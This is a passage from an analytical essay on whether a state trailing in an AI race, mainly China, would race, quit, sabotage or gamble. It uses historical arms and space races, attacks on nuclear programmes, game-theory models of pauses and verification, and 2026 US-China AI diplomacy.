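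Avey argues that the weaker side looks for actions that would not be worth a nuclear response, and that a strong non-nuclear state has to be especially careful because it frightens its rival more. The Berlin blockade fits this argument. The Soviet Union closed the roads and railways to the city but did not shoot down the aircraft that supplied it. It took a limited risk, while Germany and Japan risked nearly everything they had.

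### Two races that states abandoned

Germany had given up a race only a few years before it gambled on submarines. At the start of the century, it set out to build a battle fleet that could challenge Britain's. HMS *Dreadnought*, which Britain launched in 1906, made older battleships obsolete, including Britain's own, and gave Germany a chance to catch up. From 1908 Germany started four large warships a year. Britain ordered eight in 1909 and could afford to keep building.

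From 1912 Germany kept building warships but stopped trying to close the gap with Britain. That year it cut construction to two or three large warships a year and began to spend more on its army, which faced France and a recovering Russia. In 1913 Admiral Alfred von Tirpitz, who had created the fleet, told a parliamentary committee that Germany could accept ten battleships for every sixteen of Britain's.

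The Soviet Union abandoned its attempt to land a man on the Moon. It approved a landing programme in 1964, three years after President Kennedy announced the American one. To save time and money, its engineers did not test the complete first stage of their N1 rocket on the ground, so the stage was first tested in flight. Both launches in 1969 failed, and the second destroyed its launch pad less than three weeks before Apollo 11 landed. The Soviet Union also sent an uncrewed probe, Luna 15, to bring back lunar soil before the Americans could. It crashed while Neil Armstrong and Buzz Aldrin were still on the Moon.

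After two more failures, the Soviet Union dropped the rocket in 1974 and concentrated on space stations. It had gambled and then quit, the pattern described in *Hail Mary Pass*, although it continued for five years after losing the race.

Second place was disappointing in both races, but it did not threaten either state's survival. Both states also had better uses for the money.

### Attacks on nuclear programmes

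During the Second World War, the Allies feared that Germany was ahead of them in developing an atomic bomb. British commandos tried to destroy a heavy-water plant in occupied Norway in 1942 and failed. Fuhrmann recounts in *Preventive War and the Spread of Nuclear Programs* that Allied bombers set back the plant's production by a few months in 1943, and that saboteurs sank the ferry carrying its heavy water to Germany in 1944. Meanwhile, the United States and Britain raced to build their own bomb. Because they were already fighting Germany, the attacks did not risk starting a war. They later learned that Germany had been far behind.

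States have attacked nuclear sites in countries without nuclear weapons more than a dozen times since 1941, usually during a war. Fuhrmann and Kreps (2012), in *Military Strikes against Iran's Nuclear Facilities*, counted only two peacetime strikes up to January 2012, Israel's raids on reactors in Iraq in 1981 and Syria in 2007. Israel and the United States bombed Iran's nuclear sites in June 2025.

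Governments have considered attacks much more often than they have carried them out. Fuhrmann's cases include about ten pairs of states in which one considered striking the other's nuclear programme but did not. Prime Minister Indira Gandhi approved a raid on Pakistan's enrichment plant at Kahuta, but India abandoned it at the last minute. In the early 1960s the United States considered using tactical nuclear weapons or Taiwanese saboteurs against Chinese nuclear plants. It also considered force against North Korea in 1994, until the two countries reached an agreement that temporarily ended the crisis.

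The response depended partly on who was in charge. A Carnegie Endowment review of work by the political scientist Rachel Whitlark attributes Kennedy's interest in attacking China's nuclear programme to his pessimism about the spread of nuclear weapons. Lyndon Johnson was more optimistic and seems to have dropped the idea shortly before China's first test.

*Targeting Nuclear Programs in War and Peace* (Fuhrmann and Kreps 2009) is a statistical analysis of attacks and serious plans for attack on nuclear programs between 1941 and 2000. Fear of retaliation or international condemnation did not seem to deter attackers. States were more likely to attack if they thought the other side might use nuclear weapons or become more aggressive.

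In individual cases, however, Fuhrmann reports that the United States held back from attacking China and North Korea partly because of the likely military consequences, and that Indian officials feared condemnation. Perhaps the threat determines whether a government considers an attack, and the likely consequences affect whether it goes ahead. That would explain why plans greatly outnumber raids.

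These cases only partly resemble that of a trailing state in AI, because the attacker was usually stronger. Israel already had nuclear weapons when it bombed Iraq and Syria, and was protecting its lead. The closest parallels are the weaker states that wanted to strike a rival with a more advanced programme. Egypt planned to destroy Israel's Dimona reactor during the crisis of 1967 but did not attack it. After Israel's raid on Iraq in 1981, Libya hoped to retaliate against Dimona, but neither Iraq nor the Soviet Union would help. Iraq fired missiles at Dimona during the 1991 Gulf War and missed by a long way.

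These states were willing to attack but lacked the means. A trailing state with good hackers and spies might have the means, although the weaker side's failures against Dimona are weak evidence of how well cyberattacks would work.

### What the record leaves out

Dramatic gambles are much easier to find in the historical record than quiet withdrawals. Much has been written about Pearl Harbor, but few people outside naval history know that Germany slowed its shipbuilding in 1912. Some gambles are also hidden. The Soviet Union denied for about twenty years that it had tried to reach the Moon first, so anyone who believed the denial would not have known about its gambles in that race or its withdrawal from it.

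A list of historical examples can mislead if historians remember gambles more often than withdrawals. Suppose 100 states fall far behind a rival, and 10 gamble while 90 give up. If historians remember nine in ten of the gambles but only one in ten of the withdrawals, the record will contain nine of each, and gambling will seem as common as giving up even though nine times as many states gave up.

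Statistical studies can reduce this problem by including cases in which nothing happened. Chiozza and Goemans included every year in which a leader started nothing, which may be one reason their results are so unfavourable to the gambling argument. Fuhrmann and Kreps included attacks that governments planned and abandoned, but they could not include plans that left no trace in the archives.

Secrecy can also hide gambles and sabotage. Horschig's data for *Turning a Blind Eye* cover preventive attacks on nuclear programmes between 1942 and 2023. Assassination was the most common method, followed by air strikes and sabotage. Attacks have become more frequent, and few governments openly admit to them. Counting only bombing raids would therefore make states look more restrained than they were.

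People describe a gamble differently when it succeeds. In December 1776, with his army shrinking and many enlistments about to expire, George Washington crossed the Delaware River to attack the garrison at Trenton. Because he won, Americans remember the crossing as brilliant generalship. A list of famous desperate gambles may therefore include too many failures and make gambling look like a worse choice than it was.

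### What separates the cases

| Trailing side | What it expected if it accepted second place | How it saw its prospects | What it did |
|---|---|---|---|
| Germany, 1917–18 | Defeat in war and danger to the regime | Worse with time | Gambled with its navy and then its army |
| Japan, 1941 | Loss of its empire and decline to a minor power | Worse with time | Attacked the United States |
| Soviet Union, 1945–49 | Exposure to American threats | Better if it built a bomb | Raced harder |
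| Germany, 1912 | A weaker navy than Britain's | Unable to match British spending | Slowed down and strengthened its army |
| Soviet Union, 1969–74 | Loss of prestige | Race already lost | Tried again, then quit |

Fear of losing distinguishes the two abandoned races from the other cases, but it does not explain why the Soviet Union raced while Germany and Japan gambled. The Soviet Union could reasonably expect to have its own bomb within several years, so waiting improved its position as long as the United States did not attack first. Japan expected to run out of oil and fall further behind in ships, so its best option got worse every month it waited.

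The states that gambled also already had a suitable weapon. Germany had its submarines in 1917 and its extra divisions in 1918, and Japan had a fleet that could reach Hawaii. A trailing state that expects to lose in two years but needs five to develop a risky alternative cannot gamble in the same way, however desperate it is.

Rulers' fears for themselves may also have mattered. The leaders who chose war in Berlin and Tokyo had reason to fear what would happen to them if they settled, whereas Stalin had no serious rival at home and could safely wait. The effect of this fear is hard to judge because, in these cases, the rulers who were most afraid for themselves also led the countries with the least time left to act.

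Five cases cannot establish which condition matters most, and the evidence about what rulers expected often comes from people who were arguing for a particular policy. At a meeting about whether to go to war, Nagano compared Japan to a dying patient, and he may have exaggerated how bad its position was. Germany's behaviour is easier to interpret because it both gave up and gambled under the same emperor and much the same political system. It gave up a naval race in 1912, when second place was bearable, and gambled in 1917, when it thought second place had become unbearable.

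## What a state trailing in AI is likely to do

Most people who apply these theories to AI treat the United States as leading and China as trailing. China's likely behavior depends partly on how far behind it is, which nobody can measure directly.

### How far behind China is

Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, combines the results of many tests into one index. In January 2026 it estimated that the best Chinese models had trailed the best American ones by an average of seven months since 2023, with a range of four to fourteen months. A few months earlier it had put the average lag of open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, at about three months. The open-weight figure is an imperfect measure of China's position, because it includes American models such as Meta's Llama and leaves out Chinese models that their developers keep private. People sometimes use it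 that way because Chinese companies publish many of the strongest open-weight models.

The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests AI systems, compares how well models carry out cyberattacks. Hacking is only one skill, but it matters to a state considering sabotage.

All these comparisons depend on models that outsiders can test. If American companies kept their best models to themselves for three months longer than Chinese companies did, a measured lag of seven months would mean a real lag of ten.

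A lag of seven months also does not mean that China would need seven months to catch up if the United States stopped. Gan gives a formula for the difference. Let *G* be the gap in capability, *a* the laggard's own research speed, and δ the share of the gap that it closes each month by copying. If the leader stops, the gap shrinks by *a* + δ*G* a month, and the laggard catches up after

ln(1 + δ*G*/*a*)/δ

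months. If the laggard was keeping pace before the leader stopped, its lag in months was *G*/(*a* + δ*G*). Dividing one by the other shows that the catch-up time is −ln(1 − *s*)/*s* times the lag, where *s* is the share of the laggard's progress that came from copying. The table gives the catch-up time in months.

| Lag when the leader stops | 20% of progress copied | 50% copied | 80% copied |
|---|---|---|---|
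| 3 months | 3.3 | 4.2 | 6.0 |
| 7 months | 7.8 | 9.7 | 14.1 |
| 14 months | 15.6 | 19.4 | 28.2 |

Nobody knows which column applies to China. The AI Futures Project suggests a lead of four to eight months and a catch-up time of about twelve months, which Gan calculates would put the copied share between 58 and 94 percent. The formula also assumes constant speeds, whereas both countries' chip stocks are growing. In Gan's fuller model, the laggard that needs a year to catch up would need only 4.4 months if it had as many chips as the leader.

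This gives the United States a reason to restrict chip sales. In the example with a seven-month lag and 80 percent copying, halving China's own research speed would lengthen the catch-up time from 14 months to 19. Halving the rate of copying, for instance by keeping American research secret, would have the same effect.

Copying also explains how a laggard can stay about the same distance behind for years. If the leader advances at speed *v*, the gap settles at (*v* − *a*)/δ, where copying exactly makes up for the laggard's slower research. If copying supplies 80 percent of the laggard's progress, halving the leader's speed would shrink the capability gap to three-eighths of its size. The lag would fall only from 7 months to a little over 5, because the leader would take twice as long to make the same progress. An index that measures the lag in months could therefore leave out most of the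 laggard's gain.

A seven-month lag is shorter than any of the drop-out distances calculated earlier from Liu's model. In that model, which has no copying, a laggard this close behind would gamble. But copying lets China keep the gap steady without taking big risks.

A state that stays seven months behind will come second, so keeping pace is enough only if the finish is distant or second place is tolerable. Estimates of when the finish will come differ widely. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung, 2026) cites a 2023 survey in which 2,778 AI experts gave an even chance that AI would outperform humans at nearly all tasks by 2047. It adds that many people now expect this within a decade. A government that believed the survey would have much less reason to gamble now than one that expected the finish in 2030.

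### What China is doing

China has not given up. Roussel and colleagues mention Eddie Wu, chief executive of the Chinese company Alibaba, who announced a roadmap to superintelligence and more than $53 billion of investment. The investment is spread over three years, though, and Amazon, Microsoft, Alphabet and Meta each invested more in 2025 alone.

Contest theory predicts that a discouraged laggard will spend less than the leader. But American export controls limit the chips that Chinese companies can buy, so their low spending may reflect a shortage of chips rather than discouragement.

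Chinese companies also keep releasing new models, often with open weights. This resembles the race with battle prizes, since a new model brings customers and influence abroad even if it is not the best in the world. Publishing the weights also helps rivals, which a state planning a surprise breakthrough would probably avoid. However, outsiders cannot tell from the published models what Chinese laboratories are holding back.

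Rendall and colleagues doubt that the United States and China are racing to superintelligence. They do not see the secrecy and technology controls that marked the nuclear arms race, and China's public statements and behaviour do not obviously suggest that it is trying to get there first. They quote Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, who studies the politics of AI, as concluding that the story of a Chinese race for lasting dominance is "almost entirely constructed and promoted by US-associated actors". Technology companies, which lobby against regulation, stand to gain from that story.

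This is reasonable evidence against an open, all-out race, but weaker evidence against secret plans, since the Soviet Union denied its Moon programme for two decades. Rendall and colleagues also warn that China might start racing if it came to believe the United States already was.

At a summit in Washington in September 2026, the American and Chinese governments agreed to hold a dialogue on AI and set up a channel for reporting serious incidents. *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes both governments' announcements, which are nearly identical except that the American one refers to "super intelligence" and the Chinese one to AI. President Trump uses "super intelligence" for AI in general, so the difference is less significant than it looks.

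In a speech on 10 November, US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said the dialogue between the US and China should prevent misunderstandings and let the two countries compare how they test advanced models before release. He also said they would keep competing, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026).

Trump and Xi Jinping met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. Bessent said afterwards that they had agreed humans should always be involved in military decisions made with AI. Rediff's *Humans Will Always Control AI In Military Situations* (2026) also reports that, according to China's state news agency, Xi called for the two countries to keep AI under human control.

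The next day Trump announced that there would be "joint guardrails" on AI, though he had said in September that he was reluctant to add any. KJZZ's *Trump touts meeting with Xi and Putin but offers few results* (2026) reports that he gave no details of what they would be, when the two sides would negotiate them or how they would apply.

Neither country has agreed to slow down. Trump said at the same press conference that he wanted China to have only older American chips. BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (2026) reports that the United States tightened its chip export limits just before the Shenzhen meeting.

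China's visible conduct therefore looks most like steady racing on a smaller budget than its rival's, combined with diplomacy that requires little sacrifice. It does not look like quitting, and there is no public sign of a desperate gamble. This does not settle which theory is right, because Chinese leaders may not think the race is close to a decisive end. If Mazarr is right that Chinese experts see no moment of great danger approaching, the conditions that would make a trailing state quit or gamble do not yet exist.

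### Why the leader's promises are hard to trust

In principle, a trailing state could agree to restrain itself in return for a share of the benefits of advanced AI. But the leader would have to deliver that share later, when it was much stronger and could more easily break its promise. James Fearon described this difficulty, known as the commitment problem, in *Rationalist Explanations for War* (1995), and Robert Powell developed it in *War as a Commitment Problem* (2006).

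Suppose two states share something worth 1 a year forever. With a discount factor of 0.9, the whole stream is worth 10. The winner of a war would get all of it, but fighting would reduce each side's payoff by 2. This year each side has an even chance of winning, so war is worth 0.5 × 10 − 2 = 3 to each. A deal that gave one state 40 percent every year would be worth 4 to it and 6 to its rival, so both would prefer the deal to war.

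But suppose the first state's chance of winning will drop to 10 percent next year. War would then be worth 0.1 × 10 − 2 = −1 to it, so it would not fight even if it got nothing, and its rival would have no reason to keep making concessions. The most the rival can reliably offer is everything it has this year, which is worth 1. The declining state does better by fighting now, which has an expected value of 3, even though both states would have preferred the deal.

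Whether the declining state fights depends heavily on how fast it declines. If its chance of winning fell only from 50 to 46 percent next year, war would still be worth 2.6 to it then, and its rival would have to offer at least that much to keep the peace. The rival could therefore make peace worth up to 1 + 0.9 × 2.6 = 3.34, which is more than the 3 from fighting now. Powell argues that large and rapid shifts in power cause bargaining to fail. An AI breakthrough that multiplied the leader's power within months would be such a shift, but slow progress over twenty years might leave room for a deal.

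War would be less attractive between nuclear powers than it is in the example. If war cost each side more than 4, the declining state would accept the 1 it was offered this year, with no guarantee about later years. So for China and the United States, the commitment problem is more likely to prevent a reliable deal than to cause a war.

A deal would be easier to trust if it stopped the balance of power from shifting or gave the laggard something the leader could not take back. A verified pause would meet the first condition by keeping the gap the same, while a promise to share future profits would meet neither. Rendall and colleagues note that very capable AI might help countries monitor agreements and make binding commitments, but the laggard would need that help before the leader had such a system.

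### When both states would rather hold back

Some economists and philosophers argued in 2026 that restraint could serve each state's own interests. Roussel and colleagues work out how bad a loss of control must be before a state would rather pause than race. They set the value of winning safely at 1 and measure the harm against it. The next table applies their formulas to a contest in which the winner takes everything, racing carries a 15 percent risk of disaster and there is little uncertainty about what it takes to win.

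| Leader's chance of winning if both do the same | Harm from losing control | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | Below 1.6 | Both race |
| 50% | 1.6 to 8.9 | Both race or both pause, depending on trust |
| 50% | Above 8.9 | Both pause |
| 90% | Below 1.0 | Both race |
| 90% | 1.0 to 3.7 | Leader pauses, laggard races |
| 90% | Above 3.7 | Both pause |

When the leader is well ahead, it can pause while the laggard races, an outcome Roussel and colleagues call Subversion. The leader will probably win anyway, so it has little to gain from taking risks. The laggard has a 10 percent chance of winning if both pause, but a 33 percent chance if it races while the leader pauses. If winning is worth 1 and the harm from a disaster is 3, racing is worth 0.13 to the laggard and pausing 0.10. The laggard would therefore risk disaster for both countries for a very small gain.

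The leader could make the laggard more cautious by making second place better. If losing safely were worth 0.3 instead of 0, the laggard would pause once the harm exceeded 2.3, rather than 3.7.

In the model, the choice is made only once, and both states see the danger in the same way. A state that pauses still has some chance of winning, so a pause here is closer to careful development than to a complete halt.

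*Cooperating against Catastrophe* describes a contest in which the players can change speed at any time. Safety research advances at a fixed rate, and a player whose AI gets ahead of it risks a disaster that would end both players' income. In one equilibrium, both players race. In the other, called pacing, the leader holds back while the follower catches up, and then both advance only as fast as safety research allows.

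Pacing would give the trailing state parity without a gamble, but the leader would have to give up its lead. Suppose safety research moves at a fraction *g* of full development speed, a player's own progress raises its income at a rate α, and its rival's progress lowers that income at a rate β. If the hazard from racing is below (1 − *g*)(α − β), the players cannot sustain pacing. If it is above (1 − *g*)α, mutual racing is no longer an equilibrium. Between those values, either pacing or mutual racing can persist.

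With *g* at 0.5, α at 2 and β at 1, the two limits are 0.5 and 1. With a hazard of 0.9, for example, a leader that slows down gets a payoff of 0.3396 if its rival keeps racing after catching up, compared with 0.3448 if the leader never slows down. The leader therefore needs to be confident that its rival will also slow down once it catches up. If safety research moved at 90 percent of full speed, the limits would fall to 0.1 and 0.2, so even a fairly small danger could sustain restraint.

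Pacing can survive a longer delay in seeing a rival's progress when the danger is greater. With these values of *g*, α and β, a discount rate of 3 and a constant hazard above the safety level, the longest delay pacing can survive is about seven times as long at a hazard of 0.9 as at 0.6. States that feared disaster more could therefore accept poorer inspections.

*Racing to Ruin* (Fudenberg and Koh 2026) models players who cannot restart once they have stopped. Each player continues while the gain from a little more development exceeds the added risk. For example, if another month would permanently raise a player's income by 3 percent, the player continues when the chance of disaster is 2 percent and stops when it reaches 3 percent. If each player immediately sees the other stop, neither goes past that point.

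If news that a player has stopped travels slowly enough, there are equilibria in which neither player ever stops and disaster is certain. Even when news travels faster, each player would like the other to stop first. The outcome also depends on whether each player thinks its rival might be irrational and never stop. With little trust, both race to disaster. With moderate trust, the players can either stop immediately or race endlessly, and faster news can at first make things worse by encouraging each player to wait for the other to stop.

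Fudenberg and Koh model firms but think their results may apply to the United States and China. Unlike firms, states have armies, and they do not usually fall behind for lack of profit, so the model's exact limits matter less than the importance of trust and of seeing what the rival is doing.

### How long a pause could last

Gan uses an example to calculate how likely inspectors must be to catch cheating in time to deter a country from secretly advancing during a pause. Each country gets a payoff of 2.5 if both pause and 1.0 if both race. If one secretly advances and its rival does not respond, the cheater gets 3.2 and the rival gets 0.6. If inspectors catch the cheating in time, the rival resumes development and the cheater gets only 1.0. Cheating is no longer better than pausing once the chance of being caught in time reaches about 32 percent, because 0.68 × 3.2 + 0.32 × 1.0 ≈ 2.5.

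The agreement becomes harder to sustain over time. Both countries' stocks of chips keep growing during the pause, so a laggard that cheated would catch up faster. In the example, its catch-up time falls from 12 months at the start to 8.6 after a year and 5.7 after two years. Inspectors therefore have to work faster and faster, and after about 19 months the monitoring costs more than the agreement is worth to either country. Halving the cost of monitoring would extend the limit to about 32 months, which is still much shorter than the five-year pause in Plan A.

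These numbers come from assumed payoffs, so they cannot predict how long a real pause would last. They may be too optimistic for a state that fears for its survival. At the 32 percent level, a secret advance would still succeed two times in three. Reducing that to one time in ten would take about six times as much monitoring, over three times what the two countries would be willing to pay for at the start.

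However, a laggard that breaks out successfully might still lose the contest. In the same calibration, a laggard that secretly advances throughout a three-year pause overtakes the leader for a while. But its own research runs at only about 13 percent of the leader's speed, and the leader still finishes first once the leader restarts. Cheating for a temporary lead is worthwhile only if the laggard can use that lead before the leader recovers.

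In Gan's model, a laggard that has nearly given up cannot credibly threaten to resume development if its rival cheats on a pause. Each country in the example expects half of the control that the winner of a renewed race would gain. Resuming after the rival cheats then recovers 1.2 and loses 0.8, so the threat is believable. If the laggard expected less than a third of the control, it would recover less than 0.8 and do better to stay paused, so the leader could cheat without consequences. A trailing state that wants a deal therefore has to remain a serious competitor, which may be one reason for China to keep racing while it negotiates.

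### Whether a trailing state would start a war

States have sometimes started preventive wars when they feared a rival would gain a decisive advantage. Rendall and colleagues give reasons to doubt that this would happen over AI. Superintelligence is still a theoretical possibility, and officials may dismiss it as science fiction. An attack might not eliminate the rival's programme, and it is unclear whether cyberattacks would be enough. The United States and China both have nuclear weapons, and it is hard to imagine either going to war to stop an activity that looks harmless.

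Some of these reasons could weaken. Trump and Xi already discuss superintelligence, although BigGo Finance reports that they did not define it. Trump told reporters that "it may be too super". If AI systems were visibly improving themselves very quickly, officials would find it harder to dismiss the danger or to see AI development as harmless. Rendall and colleagues think that a state might then accept a risk of nuclear war, as the United States did during the Cuban missile crisis of 1962.

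Nuclear weapons would still make a deliberate attack extremely dangerous, unless advanced AI could neutralise them. Fearon doubts that it could and expects countermeasures that even a superintelligent system would struggle to overcome. A trailing state that agreed with him would have much less reason to strike first.

War could also start by mistake. Nobody can count AI capabilities the way they count missiles, so both sides might expect to win. One side might enter a confrontation without knowing that its rival had already hacked its computer systems. Rendall and colleagues add that automating launch decisions might appeal to weaker states that are losing ground, and cite the Soviet "dead hand" system as a precedent. The Shenzhen understanding that humans should always be involved in military decisions addresses this danger, but neither government has said how the other could check that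 it is complying.

Taiwan is probably the most likely place for a crisis. It produces a large share of the world's advanced chips, and China claims it as its territory. An AI race would give the United States and China more reason to care who controls Taiwan, but the dispute over it could lead to war even without one. If war broke out, it would be hard to tell how much AI had contributed.

Rendall and colleagues do not estimate how likely any of this is, and they stress that the effects of advanced AI are hard to predict. Delaney's estimates for China concern sabotage, most of which would fall far short of war. A deliberate preventive war over AI alone seems unlikely as long as the danger remains uncertain and both sides can retaliate with nuclear weapons.

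### What to watch for

The table combines the conditions into six situations. Each prediction is a tendency, because the models differ in details and governments may misjudge their own position. China in late 2026 fits the top row.

| Gap | Finish | Cost of losing | Available disruption | Chance of a deal | Likely behaviour | Signs |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small and steady | Distant or doubtful | Moderate | Risky, with little to gain | Narrow deals only | Steady racing, with much copying | Regular model releases; growing investment; talks about incidents and testing |
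| Small | Near | Very high | Weak | Poor | Risky research | Chips moved to one untried project; shorter safety tests; less publishing |
| Large | Near | Moderate | Weak | Little to offer the leader | Giving up at the frontier | Cancelled training runs; chips and staff moved to applications |
| Large | Near | Very high | Effective and deniable | Poor | Sabotage, or threats of it | Break-ins at data centres and chip suppliers; specific public warnings |
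| Large | Near | Very high | Only open military strikes | Poor | Last stand in research; small chance of war | Emergency funding; ultimatums; military alerts, especially around Taiwan |
| Small or moderate | Some years away | High for both, including loss of control | Enough to worry the leader | Good, if each can check the other | Agreed slowdown | Declared chip stocks; inspectors in data centres; matching pauses |
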